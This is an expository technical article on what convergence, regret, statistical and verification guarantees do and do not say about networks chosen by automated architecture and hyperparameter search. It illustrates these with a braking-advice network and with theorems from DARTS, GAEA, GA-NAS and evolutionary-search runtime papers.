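# Formal guarantees for automatically designed neural networks

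## What is automated architecture search, and what would a guarantee about its result say?

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses software to choose a neural network's layers, connections and sizes. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of simple operations. These operations contain adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training the network on data. Engineers long chose the operations and their arrangement by hand. In 2017 several research groups showed that software could do this, first with reinforcement learning (trial and error steered by a reward) and shortly afterwards with evolutionary algorithms. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (Wistuba, Rawat and Pedapati, 2019) reports that those early searches took hundreds of hours on graphics processors (GPUs).

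### The parts of a search

An architecture search consists of a search space, a search strategy and a way to estimate performance. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) credits this division to Elsken and colleagues (2019).

The search space is the set of all architectures the search may return. Wistuba and colleagues describe an architecture as a graph in which each node has an operation and a list of the earlier nodes that feed it. The simplest spaces contain only chains, where every node feeds the next. Richer ones allow connections that skip ahead. Cell-based spaces restrict the search to one small graph, the cell, which is repeated according to a fixed template to build the full network. Designers also exclude arrangements they expect to perform poorly, so the space already reflects a good deal of human judgement.

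The search strategy picks the next candidate to try. Besides reinforcement learning and evolution, *Neural Architecture Search for Traffic Prediction* (2026) lists gradient-based methods and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. In some newer systems, a language model writes the candidates.

Performance estimation gives each candidate a score. Fully training every candidate usually takes too much computation, so most searches rely on a proxy score, such as accuracy after a shortened training run or accuracy with weights that many candidates share. The same survey warns that a traffic model that does well on one stretch of data may do badly in another period or another city, and a proxy score has the same weakness.

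*NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) expresses the whole task as an optimisation over architectures and weights. Written as two nested problems, it is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{val}}(a, w^*(a)), \qquad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \mathrm{Loss}_{\mathrm{train}}(a, w).$$

Here $A$ is the search space, $a$ one architecture and $w$ its weights. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The outer problem compares the trained candidates by their accuracy on validation data, which training did not use.

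Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) is the automated choice of settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) also counts depth, width and layer type as hyperparameters. By that definition, NAS is the branch of HPO that deals with structure. Researchers have developed separate tools for the two mainly because a learning rate is a single number, while a graph of operations must be encoded before most optimisers can handle it.

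For example, *DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redesigns a 36-layer language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to run more efficiently on long texts. Each layer of the original uses full attention, which compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with all earlier ones. The search can keep full attention in a layer, limit it to the most recent 512 tokens, or replace it with linear attention, which carries a compressed summary of the text so far. One layer is fixed during the search, so there are $3^{35}$ possible architectures, about 50 million billion. The strategy blends the three operations in every layer and adjusts the proportions by gradient descent. At the end, each layer keeps the operation with the largest share. The score measures how closely the blended model reproduces the original's outputs, minus a penalty for computationally demanding attention.

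One run takes about 20 minutes on a single GPU, though the main results needed about 50 runs. At a budget equal to nine full-attention layers, the result scored 87.63 on a long-text benchmark, against 86.31 for the best earlier method of choosing layers. The weights stay frozen during the search. Once the architecture is settled, Chen and colleagues train all the weights of the final model for about ten hours on two GPUs, and they never put the blended model that was scored into use.

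### A network that advises braking

To see what a guarantee could cover in a small case, suppose a carmaker wants a network that advises a vehicle when to brake. Its inputs are the distance to the nearest obstacle and the speed at which the gap is shrinking, and its outputs are a score for "brake" and a score for "hold". The higher score becomes the advice. The search space has 20 architectures, with one to four hidden layers of equal width (4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units). Every unit is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each architecture can be trained with ten settings, which combine five learning rates with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The search therefore covers 200 candidates and combines NAS and HPO.

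The safety requirement is that the network must advise braking whenever an obstacle is near and closing. A specification has to replace "near" and "closing" with numbers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests an emergency braking system with distances from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 30. With those ranges read as metres and metres per second, and with "near" set at 20 metres and "closing" at 5 metres per second, the specification is

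$$\forall (d, v):\quad (0 \le d \le 20) \wedge (5 \le v \le 30) \;\Rightarrow\; f_{a,w}(d,v)_{\text{brake}} > f_{a,w}(d,v)_{\text{hold}}.$$

- $\forall (d,v)$ means "for every pair of values", including all the fractions between any two test points.
- $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres, and $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second, positive when the gap shrinks.
- $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". Where the condition on the left is false, the formula demands nothing.
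- $f_{a,w}$ is the function that the network computes, with architecture $a$ and trained weights $w$. The subscripts "brake" and "hold" pick out its two scores.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls the left side of such a formula the precondition and the right side the postcondition. *Reluplex* (2017) had earlier examined properties of this form in networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One property requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, approaching, and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. All 42 networks tested on that property satisfied it.

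Plain ranges are practical because VNN-LIB, the standard format for such problems, lets a designer set bounds on each input and output, as *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes. But they are crude. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so a network can meet the specification while the car still hits the obstacle. *Closing the Loop* sets the stronger requirement that the vehicle stop before the distance reaches zero, and proving this requires equations for the vehicle's motion as well as the network. The braking formula also takes $d$ and $v$ as given, but in the system that *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) studies, the vehicle brakes only if a camera-based detector notices the obstacle. Some people, including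 the 2021 textbook's author, hold that specification is harder than verification, and this two-input example gives some support to that view.

### Four different claims

A supplier who calls the selected network "guaranteed" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it states for the braking network | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimality | No other candidate among the 200 has validation accuracy more than half a point higher | Training all 200, or a theorem about the search strategy |
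| Average error | With 95% confidence, the advice is wrong in at most 1% of encounters | A statistical test on calibration data, kept out of the search |
| Specification | The trained network satisfies the braking formula at every point of the region | A proof by a verifier, a program that tries to prove such formulas |
| Running software | The program in the vehicle satisfies it too | An analysis of the code, the arithmetic and the hardware |

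A near-optimality guarantee concerns regret, the gap between the best candidate found and the best in the search space. If the space contains only 200 small networks, an engineer can train them all and select the one with the highest validation accuracy, which makes the regret in that measure zero. Zero regret means only that no other candidate scored higher, so if the braking advice from all 200 comes too late, the selected network's does too.

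The average-error claim has an absolute standard. Farzaneh and Simeone define the risk of a configuration $\lambda$ as its expected loss on a new example, $R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[L_\lambda(X,Y)]$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct answer, and $L_\lambda$ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The claim for a selected configuration $\hat\lambda$ is then

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

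For the braking network, $\alpha$ limits the share of encounters with wrong advice to 1%, and $\delta$ limits the chance that an unlucky calibration sample led to a false assurance to 5%. Ordinary HPO provides neither limit. Farzaneh and Simeone call it best-effort because it minimises the error measured on a finite sample and can favour a candidate whose measured error was low by chance.

A network with a low average error can still fail in particular situations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes a car controller with two layers of 16 neurons that chose between braking, idling and accelerating behind another car. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated starts in which the car ahead could brake hard. If those starts were independent and played no part in choosing the network, the crash rate for starts of that kind is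 below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The verifier then examined every state from which timely braking would still prevent a collision, and found 11,059 regions of inputs where the network chose an action that the safety proof does not allow. Simulations started from sample points in those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard. The verification also allowed for up to five cars, and the team had thinned the traffic to generate its starting states, so part of the difference probably comes from situations that the simulator seldom produced but that may occur on a real road.

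Conversely, satisfying the braking formula does not imply that a network is accurate. A network that advises braking on every input satisfies the formula, but it would make the car unusable. The specification therefore needs an accuracy requirement as well.

A proof about a network may not hold for the running software, which also depends on the computer's arithmetic and the code around the network. Most proofs treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, whereas a chip rounds them. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong. The surrounding code can cause worse errors. Prebet and colleagues found that, in the controllers supplied with their case study, "brake" only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car moving at 10 with a target of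 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. A correct proof that the network advises braking would not have shown that the car slows down.

### An architecture is not yet a network

The braking formula contains both $a$ and $w$, and whether it is true usually depends on $w$. Take an architecture even simpler than the 20 in the search space, with no hidden layer, in which the "brake" score minus the "hold" score equals $w_1 d + w_2 v + b$. Suppose one training run ends with $-d + v + 20$. The smallest value in the specified region is 5, at the corner $d = 20$, $v = 5$, so the difference is positive throughout the region and the network passes. Suppose a second run ends with $-d + v + 10$. At the same corner the difference is $-5$, so the advice is "hold" and the network fails. The failures fill only 2.5% of the region, and a validation set with few examples there might not show any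 difference between the two networks.

Le and Cao measured the effect of the random seed, the number that fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. They trained ten networks of one architecture on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then gave a verifier five minutes for each of 100 images to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.007 could not alter the network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the ten networks. The verifier succeeded on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, detecting frost in images of Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and at most 11.8 points for the share of images with a proof.

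Le and Cao call the work preliminary, and ten seeds of one small architecture are weak evidence for the exact figures. A missing proof can also mean that the verifier ran out of time. But the two spreads differ so much that accuracy is clearly a poor predictor of which training run will pass verification.

One response is to train several times and keep the network that passes. Le and Cao object that this makes the seed another tuned setting, and that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on others. On the Mars images, the correlation between results on two halves of the test set fell as low as 31.1%. The objection is strong when the proofs cover small neighbourhoods of sampled images, since each new image has its own neighbourhood to check. It is much weaker for the braking formula, where one proof covers the whole region.

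*Reluplex* is an older example. Its 45 aircraft networks share one architecture, yet one property held for only 1 of the 36 networks tested. The networks were designed to differ, since each handled a different combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation, and the 35 failures later turned out to be acceptable behaviour. Still, nobody could have predicted from the architecture alone which network satisfied the property.

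Some properties do depend only on the architecture. If the network's last step overrides the scores and outputs "brake" whenever $d \le 20$ and $v \ge 5$, the formula holds under any weights. Without such a mechanism, a proof applies to only one set of weights and no longer holds after retraining. This matters for NAS because many searches evaluate one network and deliver another. DASH retrains every weight after the search. In cell-based searches, according to Wistuba and colleagues, the final network often repeats the cell more times and has more filters in each layer than any candidate the search evaluated, so a proof about a candidate would not apply to the final network.

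## Does the search converge on the best architecture?

A search converges when the candidate it would return, or that candidate's score, settles as the search runs longer. It may settle on an architecture much worse than the best one. Most published NAS theorems either leave this possibility open or rule it out only for a simplified problem. Random search is a useful standard for judging these theorems because its guarantee needs very few assumptions.

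### Random search

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the search space is acceptable, and that each draw picks a candidate uniformly at random. One draw misses the acceptable part with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. If any candidate in the top 5% will do, this comes to 58.4, so 59 draws are enough. The formula does not depend on the size of the space. The space used by DARTS, a gradient-based method explained below, has about $1.1\times10^{18}$ architectures (Xie, Chen and colleagues, *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, 2020), and 59 draws give the same 95% chance there. In the braking example of 200 candidates, the chance rises to about 97% if the engineer never draws the same candidate twice.

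The weakness is that a candidate in the top 5% can still perform poorly. If only one candidate in 10,000 is acceptable, the same formula gives about 30,000 draws. At one GPU-hour per candidate, that would take more than three years on a single GPU.

Researchers can check the arithmetic on NAS-Bench-201, a public table of 15,625 small image-classification networks that have already been trained. In *Generative Adversarial Neural Architecture Search*, Changiz Rezaei, Han and colleagues (2021) looked up 500 randomly chosen networks in each run. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best of the 500 ranked about 31st on average, which matches the expected rank of $(15{,}625+1)/(500+1) \approx 31.2$. The best of the 500 had an average accuracy of 94.11%, against 94.37% for the best network in the table. Random search thus came within 0.3 points of the optimum on average,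 although each run had only a 3.2% chance of drawing the best network. For many purposes this is good enough, and a theorem about finding the best network would add little.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluation ranks candidates correctly. If the search uses a proxy score, 59 draws probably include a candidate in the top 5% by that proxy, but that candidate may not be in the top 5% after full training.

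Methods that learn from earlier scores, such as Bayesian optimisation, can find a high-ranking architecture with fewer evaluations, but only if those scores help predict the scores of untested architectures. A convergence theorem has to state this condition as an assumption.

### Differentiable search as two nested problems

DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, works like the DASH search in the previous section: gradient descent adjusts a blend of operations, and only the strongest remain at the end. On each connection of the search network, the blend is

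$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o} \theta_o\, o(x), \qquad \theta_o \ge 0, \quad \sum_o \theta_o = 1.$$

The number $\theta_o$ is the share of operation $o$. All architectures use the same weights, so one training run replaces thousands.

Bodin, Tomasi and Dai (2021), in *Making Differentiable Architecture Search Less Local*, write this as the nested problem from the previous section, with the shares in place of a single architecture and a validation loss in place of accuracy:

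$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta, w^*(\theta)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(\theta, w).$$

Finding the fully trained weights $w^*(\theta)$ after every small change in $\theta$ would require a complete training run each time. DARTS takes a shortcut and replaces $w^*(\theta)$ with the result of a single training step:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta, w^*(\theta)\big) \approx \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta,\; w - \xi \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(\theta, w)\big),$$

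where $\xi$ is the learning rate for the weights. The search then alternates between updating $w$ and updating $\theta$.

This shortcut makes the search practical to run but harder to analyze. The weights are never fully trained, so the direction in which $\theta$ moves only approximates the one that the nested problem requires. According to *Geometry-Aware Gradient Algorithms for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Khodak and colleagues, 2020), convergence for the nested problem is known only under very strong assumptions, such as a unique solution to the inner problem. Neural networks generally don't have a unique solution, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A braking network with one layer of four different hidden units therefore has at least 24 equally good settings of its weights.

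### The GAEA update and its theorem

Li and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the problem. They treat the shares as ordinary learned parameters and minimise one loss over both:

$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\ f(w,\theta) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell\big(h_{w,\theta}(x), y\big).$$

Here $T$ is the training data, $h_{w,\theta}$ is the blended network, and $\ell$ measures its error on one example. The objective no longer uses validation data.

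Their method, GAEA (Geometry-Aware Exponentiated Algorithm), also changes how the shares move. DARTS lets the underlying numbers take any value and converts them into shares afterwards. GAEA works on the shares directly. If $g_o$ is the gradient for operation $o$, meaning the rate at which the loss rises with its share, and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

$$\theta_o^{\text{new}} = \frac{\theta_o\, e^{-\eta g_o}}{\sum_{o'} \theta_{o'}\, e^{-\eta g_{o'}}}.$$

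Suppose three operations start with equal shares, their gradients are 1, 0 and −1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one step the shares are about 19%, 31% and 51%. If the gradients stay the same, a second step gives 9%, 24% and 67%. The multiplication quickly concentrates the share on one operation, which helps when the search later has to discard the others.

The same formula comes from mirror descent, a general method. Each step of ordinary gradient descent balances reducing the loss against the squared distance moved. Mirror descent allows other measures of distance. GAEA uses relative entropy, which is $\sum_o u_o \ln(u_o/\theta_o)$ for a move from $\theta$ to $u$. This measure suits quantities that must add up to one. Li and colleagues' analysis finds that using it can reduce the bound on the number of steps by a factor as large as the number of operations on each connection.

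Their theorem covers a procedure that, at each step, chooses at random whether to update the weights or the shares. To bring the expected value of a stationarity measure, explained below, down to $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

$$N = \frac{16\,\gamma F\,(G_w^2 + G_\theta^2)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, with a step size that the theorem also specifies.

- $F$ is the loss at the start.
- $G_w$ and $G_\theta$ limit the average size of the gradients for the weights and for the shares.
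- $\gamma$ measures how far the loss is from being convex, that is, bowl-shaped.

The bound is finite and quadruples when $\varepsilon$ is halved. Li and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first finite-time convergence guarantee for gradient-based NAS.

The theorem assumes that the gradients have bounded average size and that the loss becomes convex after adding a fixed multiple of the function that defines the distance. The second assumption holds for every smooth loss and some losses with kinks, but not for a loss with a sharp ridge, because adding a smooth function cannot remove a ridge. ReLU units can create ridges, and the networks in NAS-Bench-201 contain ReLUs, so the theorem may not strictly cover the benchmark on which GAEA did best. The theorem also applies to a step picked at random from the whole run, whereas in practice searches alternate the updates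 in a fixed order and return the last step.

### What a stationary point leaves open

A stationary point is one from which no small permitted move lowers the loss to first order. Every optimum has this property, but so do many other points. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn and should output 1 for the input 1. Its squared-error loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At $w_1=w_2=0$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent started there never moves, even though the loss is 1 at that point and 0 wherever $w_1w_2=1$. Random noise usually moves a search off a point like this, but it may not move the search out of a wide valley when a neighboring valley reaches a lower loss.

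Li and colleagues measure stationarity by how far a point would move in one idealised step of mirror descent. Under a multiplicative update, an operation with a share of one in a million still has a tiny share after a moderate step, even if moving everything to that operation would lower the loss considerably. The measured movement is then close to zero, so a search that has almost eliminated a good operation can look nearly stationary. This is more likely with GAEA because it concentrates the shares quickly, which is also what makes it attractive.

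The theorem also covers only the blended network, which nobody deploys. On the DARTS search space, Li and colleagues measured accuracy after keeping only the strongest operations and leaving the shared weights unchanged. Accuracy fell from 72.17% to 15.27% with PC-DARTS, an improved version of DARTS, and from 75.07% to 33.23% when GAEA was added. Retraining recovers most of such losses, but the theorem doesn't cover removing the weaker operations or retraining.

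Further optimisation of the blended network may not help the final one either. Bodin and colleagues added random jumps to FairDARTS, another variant, so that the search could escape poor local minima, and ran it for 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 passes through the data. The blended network's test accuracy rose from 83.40% to 84.71% and then 85.10%. The accuracy of the final network, trained from scratch, fell from 97.50% to 97.25% and then 96.92%. They ran only one search at each length, so the fall of about half a point could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra optimisation improved the final network. They attribute the mismatch to the final network being larger and having discrete operations.

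Li and colleagues' results on NAS-Bench-201 show how much the choice of objective and update can matter in practice. The figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DARTS, nested objective | 54.30% |
| DARTS, single objective | 84.39% |
| GAEA, nested objective | 91.63% |
| GAEA, single objective | 94.10% |
| Best network in the table | 94.37% |

Nested DARTS converged consistently, scoring exactly 54.30% in every run, but this is 40 points below the optimum and an example of the collapse for which DARTS is known. GAEA's 94.10% is a strong result, and the single-objective search took about two and a half hours on one GPU. Changiz Rezaei and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy, 94.11%, from 500 random draws, although they could look up true test accuracies, which would normally require 500 training runs. GAEA's practical benefit here is that it needs little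 compute, since its theorem gives no reason to expect an architecture near the top of the table.

The "provable guarantees" of GAEA are limited to optimisation. Its theorem guarantees convergence to a stationary point of the loss on the data that the search used. It does not limit the difference between that loss and the loss on new examples. Such a learning guarantee would depend on the number of examples and the variety of functions that the search can choose from, and the theorem includes neither. A method could reach the exact minimum of $f$ and still have memorised its training data. This is a more pressing concern with the single objective, because the search fits the architecture to the same examples as the weights.

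### Running-time proofs for evolutionary search

An evolutionary search changes its current candidates at random and keeps the better ones. Its running time is the expected number of candidates it evaluates before it first finds an optimum. Proving a bound on this time requires a formula for the accuracy of every architecture, which real training does not provide. *A First Step Towards Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (Lv, Qian and Sun, 2024) therefore constructs an artificial problem that has such a formula.

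The problem, called UNIFORM, is to classify the points of a disc as positive or negative. The disc is divided into $n$ equal slices, where $n$ is a multiple of four, and a straight line divides each slice into a large triangle and a thin curved segment at the rim. In a quarter of the slices every point is positive, in another quarter only the triangle is, and in the remaining half only the segment is. The network has three types of building block. An A block can recognise one segment, a B block one whole slice, and a C block one triangle. One optimal network has $n/2$ A blocks, $n/4$ B blocks and $n/4$ C blocks, but it is not the only one, because an A block and a C block together can replace a B block.

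The algorithm keeps one candidate, defined by the three block counts. At each step it adds a block, removes one or converts one to another type, each with probability one third. The new candidate replaces the old one if it is at least as accurate.

A triangle has a larger area than all the segments that remain to be gained, so the search never gives up a triangle for segments. This lets the proof treat the two in turn:

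1. The search needs $n/2$ blocks of type B or C to cover the triangles. While any are missing, a step adds one with probability at least $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac29$. Each therefore takes at most 4.5 steps on average, or $9n/4$ in total.
2. At most $3n/4$ segments then remain to be corrected. Each step corrects one with probability at least $\tfrac19$, which gives at most $27n/4$ further steps.

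The proof of the lower bound assumes that the search starts with a random number of each block, up to $n/4$. On average, at least $n/4$ of the B or C blocks are then missing. Each step adds at most a third of a block on average, so the search needs at least $3n/4$ steps. Together, the two bounds show that the running time is proportional to $n$, written $\Theta(n)$. With 100 slices, the expected time is between 75 and 900 evaluations. Lv and colleagues proved the same growth rate for a version that may make several changes in one step. The two versions performed almost identically over 10,000 simulated runs at each size.

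Lv, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary NAS for Multiclass Classification*, extend the analysis to $M$ classes. Each class occupies $r$ segments, $r$ whole slices and $r$ triangles, and the network has $M-1$ cells, each with its own three block counts. The expected running time is at most of order $rM\ln(rM)$ and at least of order $rM\ln M$. The logarithm comes from steps wasted on cells that need no change. The simplest version of the algorithm changes one randomly chosen cell per step, so once only one of nine cells is incomplete, eight steps in nine are wasted on average. Allowing changes in several cells at once does not alter either bound. Lv and colleagues conclude that designers might try the simplest version first, since it has no mutation rate to set.

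Unlike the GAEA theorem, these theorems establish that the search finds the best architecture. But they apply to an artificial problem that lacks much of what makes architecture search hard. Accuracy depends only on the number of blocks of each type, and a single change can always improve an imperfect network, so the search cannot get stuck. Both papers also assume that training finds the best weights for every candidate, or nearly the best in the 2025 paper. Lv and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest that optimal training is NP-hard for networks with more than two neurons, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They add that a finite training set would make the accuracy noisy, and they leave that case to future work. They describe a running-time analysis of real NAS problems as far beyond current capability.

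In an earlier study, *Analyzing the Expected Hitting Time of Evolutionary Computation-based Neural Architecture Search Algorithms*, Lv, Qian and colleagues (2022) tried to get closer to real networks by combining theory with statistics from searches of NAS-Bench-101, a table of 423,624 trained networks. They fitted a surface to the distribution of candidates during the search and used it to estimate the least time the search should need. The estimates were below the measured running times, as a lower bound should be. A team can use such a bound to tell that its budget is too small, but not to guarantee that a larger one will succeed. Because the bound depends partly on a surface fitted to data from that table, it is only an estimate and does not carry over to a new search space.

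### What GA-NAS proves

GA-NAS, a method by Changiz Rezaei and colleagues, trains a generator network to propose architectures. In each round, the generator learns to produce architectures similar to the $k$ best found so far, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's output from those $k$. The generator then proposes a new batch, and the search evaluates every architecture in it.

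The paper's abstract claims "theoretically provable convergence guarantees". The theorem supposes that some architecture in the space scores at least $\alpha$. Write $S(x)$ for the score of architecture $x$ and $\gamma_t$ for a level that every architecture in round $t$ reaches. The theorem then requires

$$S(x_t) \ge \gamma_t \ \text{ for every } x_t \text{ in round } t, \qquad \gamma_t \ge \min(\alpha,\ \gamma_{t-1}+\delta), \qquad \delta>0.$$

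The theorem states that GA-NAS finds an architecture scoring at least $\alpha$ in a finite number of rounds. If the first level is 90%, the target is 94% and $\delta$ is half a point, the level must reach 94% after eight rounds, and every architecture in that round then meets the target. But this follows by simple addition, whatever method produced the candidates. The theorem assumes that the generator improves by $\delta$ in every round, which is the difficult part to establish.

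The proof in the appendix relaxes the condition. It adapts an argument from the cross-entropy method, a technique for estimating the probability of rare events, and requires only that a top fraction $\rho_t$ of the generator's output reach the rising level. A small enough $\rho_t$ always satisfies this if the generator has any chance of producing an architecture that meets the target. But seeing the top fraction $\rho_t$ takes on the order of $1/\rho_t$ draws, so a fraction of one in a million could require about a million evaluations in a single round. Finishing in finite time is also not in itself an advantage over random search, which finds an acceptable architecture after $1/p$ draws on average, where $p$ is the probability that a random draw is acceptable.

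The argument also assumes that, in each round, the generator matches the distribution of the best candidates as closely as its form allows. GA-NAS approximates this by reinforcement learning with rewards from the discriminator, and the proof does not include a term for the approximation error.

The experiments are much better evidence for GA-NAS than the theorem is. On NAS-Bench-101, its best network had an average rank of 2.9 after about 648 evaluations, compared with an average rank of 499 for random search with the same budget. On NAS-Bench-201, it found the best network for CIFAR-10 in 9 of 20 runs, with an average of 444 evaluations. These results are good reasons to use the method on similar search spaces, but they do not guarantee success on a new one, where there is no table of correct answers to check against.

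### Convergence applies only to the score

All these results concern the score that the search optimises. Suppose the most accurate of the 200 braking networks scores 99.4% on validation but advises "hold" in a small part of the region where the specification requires "brake". Another network scores 99.3% and satisfies the specification everywhere. A search that is certain to find the optimum will always return the first network, while a less effective search might stop at the second by luck. Better convergence therefore makes the unsafe choice more reliable, because the score doesn't measure whether a network satisfies the specification.

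UNIFORM is an exception because its score is the exact share of the disc that the network classifies correctly. A network with a perfect score misclassifies no region of positive area, so the score is a near-complete specification of correct behaviour on the disc. A score measured on a finite validation set gives no such assurance, however well the search converges. Convergence favours the braking requirement only if that requirement is part of the score or a condition that every candidate must meet.

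## When should the search stop, and what does stopping certify?

Most searches stop when a budget of evaluations or computing time runs out. The search then returns the best candidate it found, however poor, whereas some later tests on calibration data may return no candidate. Such a budget does not generally bound the regret. With random search, though, it does give some guarantee, since 59 independent draws have a 95% chance of including a candidate in the top 5%.

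A good budget is also hard to choose in advance. Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, calculated the smallest budget that would have brought at least 95% of runs within a set distance of the optimum. That budget was 8 evaluations for an income-prediction model and 227 for an artificial function with six inputs and noisy measurements. Wilson could calculate these budgets only after the runs had finished.

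Another common rule stops the search after $k$ rounds without improvement. If 10% of the space is better than the best candidate so far, 30 independent random draws all miss it with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. Thirty failures in a row are therefore fair evidence that the best candidate is in the top 10%, although a long search has many chances to produce such a run by luck. The calculation doesn't apply to searches that learn from earlier scores, because they may try 30 similar candidates in one poor region and leave a better region untouched.

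### Bayesian optimisation and its confidence bounds

A regret-based rule is based on an estimate of how much better an untried candidate could be, which requires predictions for untried candidates. Bayesian optimisation already makes such predictions, usually with a Gaussian process, to choose its next candidate.

A Gaussian process treats the scores of all candidates as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between any two scores, and similar candidates get a high correlation. Evaluating one candidate therefore changes the predictions for similar ones.

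For example, suppose the model initially expects every braking network to have a validation error of 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The search evaluates one network and measures an error of 2%, without noise. For another network whose score has correlation $\rho$ with the first, the predicted error $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percentage points, become

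$$\mu = 3-\rho, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A close relative with $\rho = 0.8$ now has a predicted error of 2.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A distant relative with $\rho = 0.1$ has a predicted error of 2.9%, with a standard deviation still almost 1 point. With more observations, the calculation uses matrices but follows the same principle.

The lower and upper confidence bounds for a candidate $\lambda$ are

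$$\mathrm{lcb}(\lambda)=\mu(\lambda)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(\lambda), \qquad \mathrm{ucb}(\lambda)=\mu(\lambda)+\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(\lambda).$$

The number $\beta$ controls how wide the bounds are. With $\sqrt\beta = 2$, the close relative's error lies between 1.0% and 3.4%, and the distant one's between 0.9% and 4.9%. A popular strategy called GP-UCB evaluates the candidate with the lowest lower bound on error. Here that is the distant network, even though its predicted error is higher, because the prediction is more uncertain.

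The same bounds limit the regret. If they all hold, the best evaluated candidate has an error no higher than the lowest upper bound among the evaluated candidates. No candidate anywhere has an error below the lowest lower bound in the search space. The regret is therefore at most

$$\bar r = \min_{\text{evaluated}} \mathrm{ucb}(\lambda) - \min_{\text{all}} \mathrm{lcb}(\lambda).$$

### How small does the regret need to be?

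The obvious rule is to stop when $\bar r$ falls below a chosen tolerance. In *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) derive a tolerance from the fact that validation error only estimates the error on new data.

Write $R(\lambda)$ for a candidate's true error and $\hat R(\lambda)$ for its validation error. Suppose the two differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{st}}$, the statistical error, for every candidate. Let $\lambda_t$ be the candidate that the search returns, $\lambda_V$ the one with the lowest validation error in the whole space, and $\lambda^*$ the one with the lowest true error. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

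$$R(\lambda_t)-R(\lambda^*) = \big[R(\lambda_t)-\hat R(\lambda_t)\big] + \big[\hat R(\lambda_t)-\hat R(\lambda_V)\big] + \big[\hat R(\lambda_V)-\hat R(\lambda^*)\big] + \big[\hat R(\lambda^*)-R(\lambda^*)\big].$$

The outer brackets are each at most $\epsilon_{\text{st}}$. The second bracket is the regret $r_t$ in validation error. The third cannot be positive, because no candidate has a lower validation error than $\lambda_V$. Hence

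$$R(\lambda_t)-R(\lambda^*) \le r_t + 2\epsilon_{\text{st}}.$$

If validation errors are accurate to within 0.3 percentage points and the regret is 0.1, the returned network's true error is at most 0.7 points higher than the best network's. Continuing the search until the regret reaches zero would lower this limit only to 0.6. The gap would reach 0.7 if, for example, the returned network had a validation error of 1.0% and a true error of 1.3%, while the best network had a validation error of 0.9% and a true error of 0.6%.

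Makarova and colleagues estimate the statistical error by cross-validation. This method splits the data into $k$ parts, trains $k$ times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out. If the $k$ errors have standard deviation $s$, the standard deviation of their average is about

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{out}}$ and $n_{\text{in}}$ are the numbers of examples left out of and used in each training run. The second term corrects for the overlap between the training sets. With ten parts, the square root is $\sqrt{1/10+1/9} \approx 0.46$.

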